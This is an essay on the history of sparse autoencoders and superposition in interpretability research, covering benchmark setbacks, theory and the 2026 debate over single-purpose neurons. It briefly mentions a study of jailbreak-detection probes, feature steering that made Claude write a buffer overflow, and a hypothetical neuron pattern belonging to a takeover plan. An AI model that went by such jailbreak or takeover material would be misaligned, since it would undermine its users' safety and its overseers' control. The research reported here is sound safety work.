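Representation engineers choose a concept, such as honesty, and look for its direction in activation space. Interpretability researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find a network's feature directions without choosing the concepts first, mainly because they thought superposition made this necessary. SAEs became fashionable in 2023 and 2024, then did worse than simpler methods in several practical tests. These failures removed much of the evidence that language models resemble the toy models. They do not show that superposition is false, and theorists and physicists kept using the toy models without SAEs.

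### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of another network. For each activation vector h, which has m numbers, it computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds h as a sum of directions, the columns of D, each multiplied by its entry in z. E, D, b and c are learned. Researchers often call the entries of z "features", but "latents" is a safer word because a latent may not match a feature that the network represents.

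With each column of D at length 1, training minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the error in reconstructing h. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its activation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The toy model and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) perform the same steps in a different order. The toy model compresses n features into m dimensions and recovers them with a ReLU, while an SAE starts from the m dimensions, expands them and compresses them again. The SAE's encoder has the same form as the toy model's readout, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where h is the m-dimensional vector. If h is a sum of feature directions and the SAE learns those directions, the encoder's output z is a list of the active features.

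The case of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows what the penalty does. Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 1, so that h = W₁. The three directions add up to zero, so h also equals

(1 + t)W₁ + tW₂ + tW₃

for any positive t. All these descriptions rebuild h perfectly, but the second kind costs λ(1 + 3t) and the first only λ, so training prefers the single direction. The penalty has a side effect too. Reporting the feature at slightly less than full strength saves more than it costs, and the best value of z₁ turns out to be 1 − λ/2. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe that it does SAEs significant harm. Some later designs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

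### Why superposition called for one

A sparse autoencoder needs more latents than a layer has dimensions only if the layer has more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought layers did have more features than dimensions, and in 2022 they suggested three responses: train networks without superposition, find the overlapping directions after training, or combine the two.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic tried the first approach, building models without superposition, and gave it up. Networks trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time had no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next word. If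 the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network gets that word right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ log 3, or 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. A year after the toy models, Anthropic's researchers had therefore found another cause of polysemantic neurons.

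The remaining approach was to find the directions afterwards, which is a sparse coding problem. Mathematicians had stronger methods for this than SAEs. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because they could train them on billions of examples, and partly because they worried that the stronger methods might recover features the network itself could not access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one layer of a language model, so the next layer can probably detect any feature that the encoder can.

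### The rise

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published their SAE paper in September 2023, a few weeks before Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs. Bricken and colleagues describe the early reports behind the earlier paper as an independent response to the toy models. They themselves studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on the model, studied one with 4,096 in detail, and found the typical latent much easier to interpret than the typical neuron. They took no position on whether the model is really made of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description.

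Templeton and colleagues then trained SAEs with about one million, four million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the SAE only on text. They could also change the model's behavior by changing a latent's value. When they set a latent for insecure code to five times its usual maximum, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw.

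In their review of earlier work, Templeton and colleagues write that interest in the toy models "triggered efforts to apply dictionary learning to decode superposition". (Dictionary learning is another name for sparse coding.) They also reported that about 65% of the latents in their largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. They had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but thought they had probably found too few, by orders of magnitude. They wrote that the theory of features and superposition "still isn't that tested".

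Readers were less cautious. Anthropic also released a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up, which made it mention the bridge in every answer. Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, thinks this demonstration led the field to commit fully to SAEs. In August 2024 Potts complained publicly that SAEs had no record of empirical successes to justify the rush. *Methodological disaster zone* (Potts, 2026), a set of notes to a comic rap about interpretability methods, dates the period when people identified interpretability with SAEs from 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. Potts works on rival methods and so is a partisan source, but Anthropic did leave a real gap by not comparing the demonstration with simply telling Claude to talk about the bridge.

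### Readers and users elsewhere

SAEs also brought the toy models to people who don't read machine learning papers. In late 2023, Scott Alexander wrote about Anthropic's results in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on his popular blog Astral Codex Ten. Before getting to SAEs, he explains the toy models at some length, including the pentagon with five concepts in two dimensions and the experiment with 400 features. He passes on a friend's warning not to expect pentagons in GPT-4, which some technical summaries leave out. But he also writes that Anthropic proved that a real network runs computations inside a simulated larger one, when the absolute-value experiment showed only that a very small network can do something of the kind.

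Other researchers applied SAEs to their own data. Some neuroscientists, for example, added an SAE to a model of recordings from the mouse visual cortex. In 2025 the Cornell computer scientists Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, who later proved the bounds on linear probes, used SAEs with two colleagues to generate hypotheses from collections of text, a task closer to social science. A researcher with restaurant reviews and their ratings, for instance, could look for latents that are more active in favorable reviews and ask what those latents respond to.

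Sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the toy models are wrong. A latent that correlates with high restaurant ratings is useful whether or not the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and a sparse description can be easier to read than a dense one even without superposition. Sparse autoencoders were also in use before the toy models, as Potts points out, when Subramanian and colleagues applied them to word vectors in 2017 in a method called SPINE. The toy models gave researchers a reason to train many more latents than the layer has dimensions, and to believe that the latents correspond to something the network itself uses. Researchers need that belief to study the network, but not to study restaurant reviews.

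### The setbacks

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks. The first was to detect whether a passage contains a concept. The score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. The second was to steer a model to include the concept in its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is low if any of the three is low. The researchers used 500 concepts at each of four places in two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2.

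| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference of means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it. It beat SAEs on both tasks. Even counting words beat SAEs at detection, with a score of 0.914.

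The concepts came from descriptions that a language model had written for the SAEs' own latents, so the list should have favored SAEs. Wu and colleagues suspect that the descriptions were often poor, and the last row of the table supports this suspicion. When they used labeled examples to choose the latent, most of the gap in detection disappeared, but steering did not improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later improved the steering as well. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. The SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still worse than prompting. Because the procedure kept only the best matches among latents that seemed to have a strong effect on the output, the results show that some latents steer well but provide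 little evidence about a typical one.

The most influential setback came in March 2025 from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors for harmful requests on prompts that used certain jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), then tested them on prompts with different jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to do well, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidents of the training data. But an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new jailbreaks, while a detector with a single SAE latent could not even fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 latents could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

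In one control, they trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of h, and those probes did worse too. So the SAE had lost some of the relevant information, and better labels for its latents would not recover it.

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs but did not call them useless. An SAE had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in accidental ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot such problems about as well. The two negative results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Potts notes with some exasperation that most earlier criticism had carried little weight, and that opinion shifted only when influential insiders turned against SAEs.

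### When the right answer is known

Practical tests can't show whether an SAE has found a network's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore used invented features, as Elhage and colleagues had. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once, and trained four SAE designs on the resulting vectors. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

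When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would have considered fairly good. But one of the three, BatchTopK, had latents close to (cosine similarity above 0.8) only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

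This is a hard test because the data are near the limit of what any decoder could untangle. The compressed sensing expression k log(n/k) comes to about 101, and the layer has 100 dimensions. Reading a feature by projecting onto its true direction would typically pick up interference of about √(20/100), or 0.45, against a signal of about 1. A real layer may be further from this limit. Still, TopK's success shows that the directions could be found, and the other designs missed them while getting similar reconstruction scores, so the failure could not be detected from those scores.

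Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on real language models and compared them with versions whose training they had restricted. In one restricted version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs did about as well as normal ones on how well a language model could describe their latents (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

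Trained directions still did better than random ones on some measures. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. In the 2,304 dimensions of the smaller Gemma model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the handicapped SAE could still move its directions much closer to features than chance would put them. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the score for editing facts fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6 in another. The frozen version did match a normal SAE at detecting concepts, with a score of 0.70, but with more than 70,000 latents, some will fit almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

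### Does the failure of SAEs count against superposition?

Superposition was the argument for SAEs, but the failure of an SAE doesn't show that superposition is false. The experiment with 3,200 directions used data with superposition built in, and three of the four SAE designs still failed.

The inference breaks down because an SAE relies on several assumptions besides superposition.

| What an SAE assumes | Evidence of trouble | Does superposition need it? |
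|---|---|---|
| Each feature has a single direction | The months form a ring in Prieto and colleagues' network | No, since features that take up several dimensions could overlap too |
| Few features are active at once, and the SAE allows for the right number | Broad latents can break up when the limit is too tight | Only in part: the toy model needs sparse features, but nobody has to know the number |
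| Each feature sits in one layer | Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features are spread over several layers | No |
| The activations determine the directions, and training finds them | SAEs with different random starts learn different latents; three designs missed nearly all the known directions | No |

The last assumption has been undermined the most. The penalty itself can push training toward the wrong latents. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together at strength 1. Two latents, one for each feature, incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs h just as well at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors latents that combine features.

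AxBench and the DeepMind study bear on whether SAE latents match the concepts people care about. In both, simpler methods outperformed SAEs by finding a direction for the concept, which fits the linear representation hypothesis fairly well. Potts concedes that the rival causal methods also start from the idea that features are directions. Linear representation does not by itself establish superposition, but the toy models depend on it more than on any other part of the theory.

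Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs because they considered an SAE about as powerful as the next layer, but that doesn't show that the next layer can't read what an SAE misses. The next layer learned to read features while the earlier layer was learning to write them, and both learned from errors in the model's predictions. An SAE has to find the directions from the activations alone, which is much harder than reading along directions already learned.

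The failures do weaken the case for superposition indirectly. Before 2025, the interpretable latents of SAEs were the most visible evidence that language models resemble the toy models. It is now clear that SAEs can score well on interpretability without having learned the right directions. The number of latents was never good evidence either, because the people who train an SAE choose that number, even when it is 34 million. Anyone who became more confident in superposition because of SAEs in 2024 should by 2026 have returned to roughly the level of confidence they had from the toy models alone. The 2026 finding that most neurons in some language models have one main function is a more direct challenge to superposition.

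Smith and colleagues are unsure whether language models have a set of "true concepts". If a language model, unlike the toy model, has no definite list of features, it is unclear what having more features than dimensions would mean.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offered an answer to that doubt in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is exactly h = Wx, where at most k of the n features in x are active and none are negative. They also assume that W never shrinks a vector with at most 2k nonzero entries by more than a fixed factor. Two different inputs with at most k active features each then can't produce the same h, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and W can't shrink it to zero.

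From this they prove that the list of features is, in a useful sense, unique. Suppose the data include enough varied examples of every combination of k features, and someone proposes another list that describes every activation exactly and meets the same condition on shrinking. The other list can never get by with fewer than k features at a time. If it has fewer features in total, it needs at least 2k of them for some input. Peng and colleagues call the original features atoms. (They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems, and published proofs checked in the language Lean.)

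Their example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk and says something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree". This vocabulary has as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk" would, and it makes the description longer.

SAEs have too few latents to include every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with s latents and the right sparsity still recovers the most common atoms, as long as its loss is close to the best possible. The guarantee covers atoms that occur more often than a constant times

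pₛ₊₁ + pₛ₊₂ + … + pₙ

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common atom. This is a weak guarantee. If the frequencies fall as 1/i², it covers about √s atoms, ignoring constants, or 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents. SAEs recovered far more in simulations.

The theory's predictions contradict the common view that SAE features are unstable. Peng and colleagues tested them by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents, 72.6% had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs for Google's model, and 69.4% did for Nvidia's. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

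These matches would be hard to explain if SAE directions stayed close to their random starting points. Suppose two latents started in unrelated directions, and after training each had a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with the same feature. The cosine between the two latents would be only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6).

The theory also explains feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE breaks up into narrower ones in a larger SAE. If the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every dog or cat is a pet, an SAE with one latent to spare learns mostly "pet". With two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent responds to all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so it has a "pet" latent again. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern with words that begin with "a", where the broad latent got worse as the SAEs grew, then recovered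 in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, which suggests that many reports of splitting come from allowing too few.

This is the best evidence so far that SAEs find something stable, but the headline figure does not show superposition. For Google's model, 72.6% of 4,096 is about 2,970 directions, fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of the model's vectors. For Nvidia's model, it is about 2,840 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Either layer could in principle hold that many features without overlap. A more relevant result, which gets less attention in the paper, comes from Peng and colleagues' comparison of the two models' largest SAEs. About 11,000 latents in one had a partner in the other that was active on much the same texts, and that is more than the number of dimensions in either model. The matched latents could still be combinations of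 fewer atoms, or clusters in the texts both SAEs were trained on, so the comparison supports superposition without proving it.

The theory also does not fully resolve Smith and colleagues' doubt. It shows that features are not arbitrary if activations are exact sums of sparse features. Whether language models meet that condition has to be tested, and Peng and colleagues have so far tested only embedding models. They name the internal layers of language models as the natural next step.

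### Did outsiders lose interest?

Much of the outside work on the toy models appeared after March 2025, which suggests that their standing didn't depend on SAEs. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore released their explanation of scaling laws that May and received their NeurIPS award at the end of the year. In 2026, Guo, Liu and Gore followed with their work on when a network keeps every feature, and the Conference on Learning Theory published the bounds on linear probes by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng. These dates can't show whether citations rose or fell, but they do rule out the possibility that outside researchers generally abandoned the toy models.

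The theorists and physicists had little reason to abandon the toy models, because their results don't use SAEs. A proof about the width of a layer holds regardless of how well anyone can recover its features, and the scaling researchers measured the overlaps between token vectors directly. The toy models' low cost may also have helped their standing. Potts estimates that the computing power to train Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, whereas a toy model needs one GPU. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues treat the theory of superposition and the recovery of features as separate subjects. They divide recovery methods into four families: SAEs and similar methods, supervised probes, methods that imitate part of a network's computation, and methods that split up its weights.

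Work that uses SAEs to take measurements is more vulnerable to doubts about them. Gorton and Lewis used how well SAEs rebuilt activations to infer that robust image classifiers have less superposition, but Korznikov and colleagues have since shown that SAEs can rebuild activations about equally well whether they find nearly all the true features or almost none. Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features, and the comparisons of image models by Sunny Liu, Issa and colleagues, also depend on SAEs finding something close to the right features. This weakens these papers' evidence from real networks but doesn't affect their arguments about toy models, where the features are known.

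Writing for general readers still explains the idea of superposition but no longer uses the name. Astral Codex Ten returned to interpretability in a later post, which draws on the system card of a 2026 Anthropic model. It opens with a history that describes a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers discovered that combinations of neurons let a model with tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of concepts, and the confusion that followed when the resulting maps proved unreliable. The post mentions neither superposition nor the toy models.

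## Does finding mostly single-purpose neurons undercut superposition?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had introduced superposition, took back much of the evidence for it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his informal essay published by Goodfire, argues that most neurons have one main purpose and that the mixed neurons in early image models had ordinary causes. If he is right, superposition is not needed to explain most neurons. But the toy model is about overlapping directions in a layer of limited width, and single-purpose neurons can still write along overlapping directions.

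### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts had been the standard example of polysemanticity since Cammarata, Olah and colleagues described it in 2020. When Cammarata looked at its images again, it seemed obvious that the neuron was responding to the V shape formed by both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes lower its activation.

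A neuron can look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. In a comment on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagined a neuron that tracks entropy. It activates more when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so someone who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic.

The neuron probably responds to more than the V shape, though. The optimized images from 2020 include whiskers and furry legs, which a pure V detector would not need. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. Even this weaker claim counts against superposition, which would put cats and cars together because they rarely interfere, not because they look alike.

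Two other results in the essay matter more for the theory. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

The other result concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. In the new last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had counted the mixed neurons in the network's later layers as support for their account, assuming that features there are rarer. Since neither the size nor the training data changed, rare features and limited room can't have been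 enough to cause the mixing.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. This differs from what the best-known toy experiments would suggest, where a shortage of dimensions made unrelated features share them. But the features in those experiments were independent, while kinds of car are closely related. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, their network also merged them once it ran out of dimensions. The smaller image networks are therefore better evidence against the assumption that features are independent than against the toy model as a whole.

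### What counts as one job?

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

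The essay's figures for language models are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, were interpretable. Using newer AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so the uncertainty comes mainly from deciding what counts as one meaning.

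For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The neurons in such models have two poles because each multiplies two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two different weighted sums of the layer's input. SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is well below zero and close to g when g is large, so it works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation a takes the sign of u.

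Counting poles makes neurons look more single-purpose than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles were single-purpose and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would be single-purpose in only 81% of neurons, and even then the two purposes might be unrelated. A neuron with unrelated purposes at its two poles would be an example of the smallest toy model, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Cammarata's measure would count it as two single-purpose poles, so a layer in which every pole was single-purpose could still represent twice as many features as it has neurons.

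The figure also depends on whether one includes weaker activations. The strongest activations of a "Trump" neuron are about Trump, while weaker ones also involve MAGA hats and people around him. Cammarata counts these related meanings as part of one job, and says the exact percentage depends on this choice and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and still finds several of the essay's examples polysemantic. But if the question is whether networks mix things arbitrarily, it is reasonable to count related meanings together. On that narrower question, Cammarata puts the figure at about 97% not arbitrary, based on strong activations in small samples.

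Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), relies less on judging whether texts are similar. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues traced what drives each neuron in another Qwen model and what uses its output, then grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Thomas McGrath, a co-author, had reproduced the toy model's basic results in 2022.

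The team also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks (groups of neurons that the model uses selectively) on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In earlier academic work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE latents.

### What a neuron adds

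Anthropic published its own study of neurons in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes when it does.

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running sum, called the residual stream, which later layers read. A neuron's contribution is its activation aᵢ times a fixed output vector wᵢ, so a layer's neurons change the stream r to

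r′ = r + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, which estimates which words a vector makes more likely. The method, as Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, is to nudge the residual stream at some layer, record how the final layer changes, and average over many texts. Shone and Dunlap then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

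In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it responds to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, as well as to John the Evangelist. But it adds "John" in both cases.

Finding mostly single-purpose neurons is evidence against one way of computing in superposition. In the 2022 absolute-value network, a neuron shared by two features sent output to both whenever it fired, and another neuron suppressed the wrong one. If language models often worked like this, Shone and Dunlap should have found many neurons that add two unrelated concepts. However, the J-lens could miss contributions that later layers use without making particular words more likely, so their 1% figure may be too low.

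### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens its abstract with networks that "pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron". It proposed superposition largely to explain such neurons, and the best-known examples came from InceptionV1. If these neurons are rarer than researchers thought, or have other causes, the theory has less to explain. Incidental polysemanticity was already one explanation that didn't require a shortage of neurons.

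Whether the residual stream has superposition is a separate question from whether neurons are single-purpose. The stream has no neurons, and neither does the main toy model's hidden layer. The neurons' contribution to the stream is a sum of their output vectors, each scaled by the neuron's activation, just as the toy model's hidden layer is a sum of feature directions scaled by feature strengths. If a neuron has one meaning, its output vector is a plausible feature direction.

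Single-purpose neurons have far more output vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of the neurons have one main meaning, an average layer has about 4,480 of them, and at most 1,600 of their output vectors can be mutually perpendicular. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the vectors would still overlap, though it would be easier to say which meanings overlap.

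Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Neurons in different layers therefore seem to write in the same coordinates, and their vectors seem to share the same limited space.

Overlapping vectors don't prove superposition, which also requires that a decoder be able to recover the features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by the group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to prevent its loss from rising more than 2.9%. As models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell, but the number rose. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 of its 1.3 million neurons across all layers.

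That is far too many for each activation to be a separate feature that later layers can read. With n = 1.3 million and k = 286,000, the compressed sensing expression k log(n/k) comes to more than 400,000, but this model's residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions. So either many of the activations are redundant, or later layers do without much of what earlier ones wrote. Nobody knows how many distinct features remain without the redundancy, so we can't tell from a count of clean neurons whether the stream represents more features than it has dimensions.

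A safety researcher would still have to understand combinations of neurons. Nanda worries that one can understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A pattern across two neurons is a direction in activation space, and describing each neuron correctly would not reveal what that direction does.

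### Who was impressed?

The most excited reactions came from people in AI who don't work on interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said the day it was published was possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning. He was more careful in a longer essay on Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he warned that Cammarata may well be wrong, either about the finding or about what it means.

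Specialists were less enthusiastic. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul, who saw the same split online. OpenAI staff from outside the field were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers said the essay was fine. Thezvi took a position in between and pointed out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison, because the first figure is for GPT-2 XL and the second is for a much newer model judged by a different standard.

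The specialists were more reserved about the larger claims than about studying neurons. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse the insides of models, announced in November on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

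Press reports mostly treated superposition as a claim about single neurons. *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*, on the Spanish technology site Xataka, defines it as a network encoding different features in one neuron because it has a limited number of neurons. Head Topics describes both polysemanticity and superposition as packing unrelated concepts into single units. The abstract of the 2022 paper invites this reading, but under this definition, finding mostly single-purpose neurons seems to refute the whole theory. Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!", 2026) went further, with a headline claiming that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The 99–100% figure in Cammarata's essay applies to the last layer of a retrained image classifier.

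### The theorists' silence

As of early December 2026, none of the theorists and physicists who had built on the toy model appears to have responded publicly to the finding. It poses little challenge to some of their work, because Liu and colleagues' scaling results and Garg and colleagues' bounds on linear probes don't require polysemantic neurons.

Finding mostly single-purpose neurons would matter more for research on computing in superposition. In the circuits that Hänni and colleagues designed, each neuron takes part in many unrelated ANDs, and in the small network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. Such neurons should look polysemantic. If most neurons in language models really serve one purpose, these models probably do little of their computing this way, although the theorems about what networks could do would still hold.

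Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, comes closest to giving a theorist's reply. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because having it in both places would create too much interference and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.
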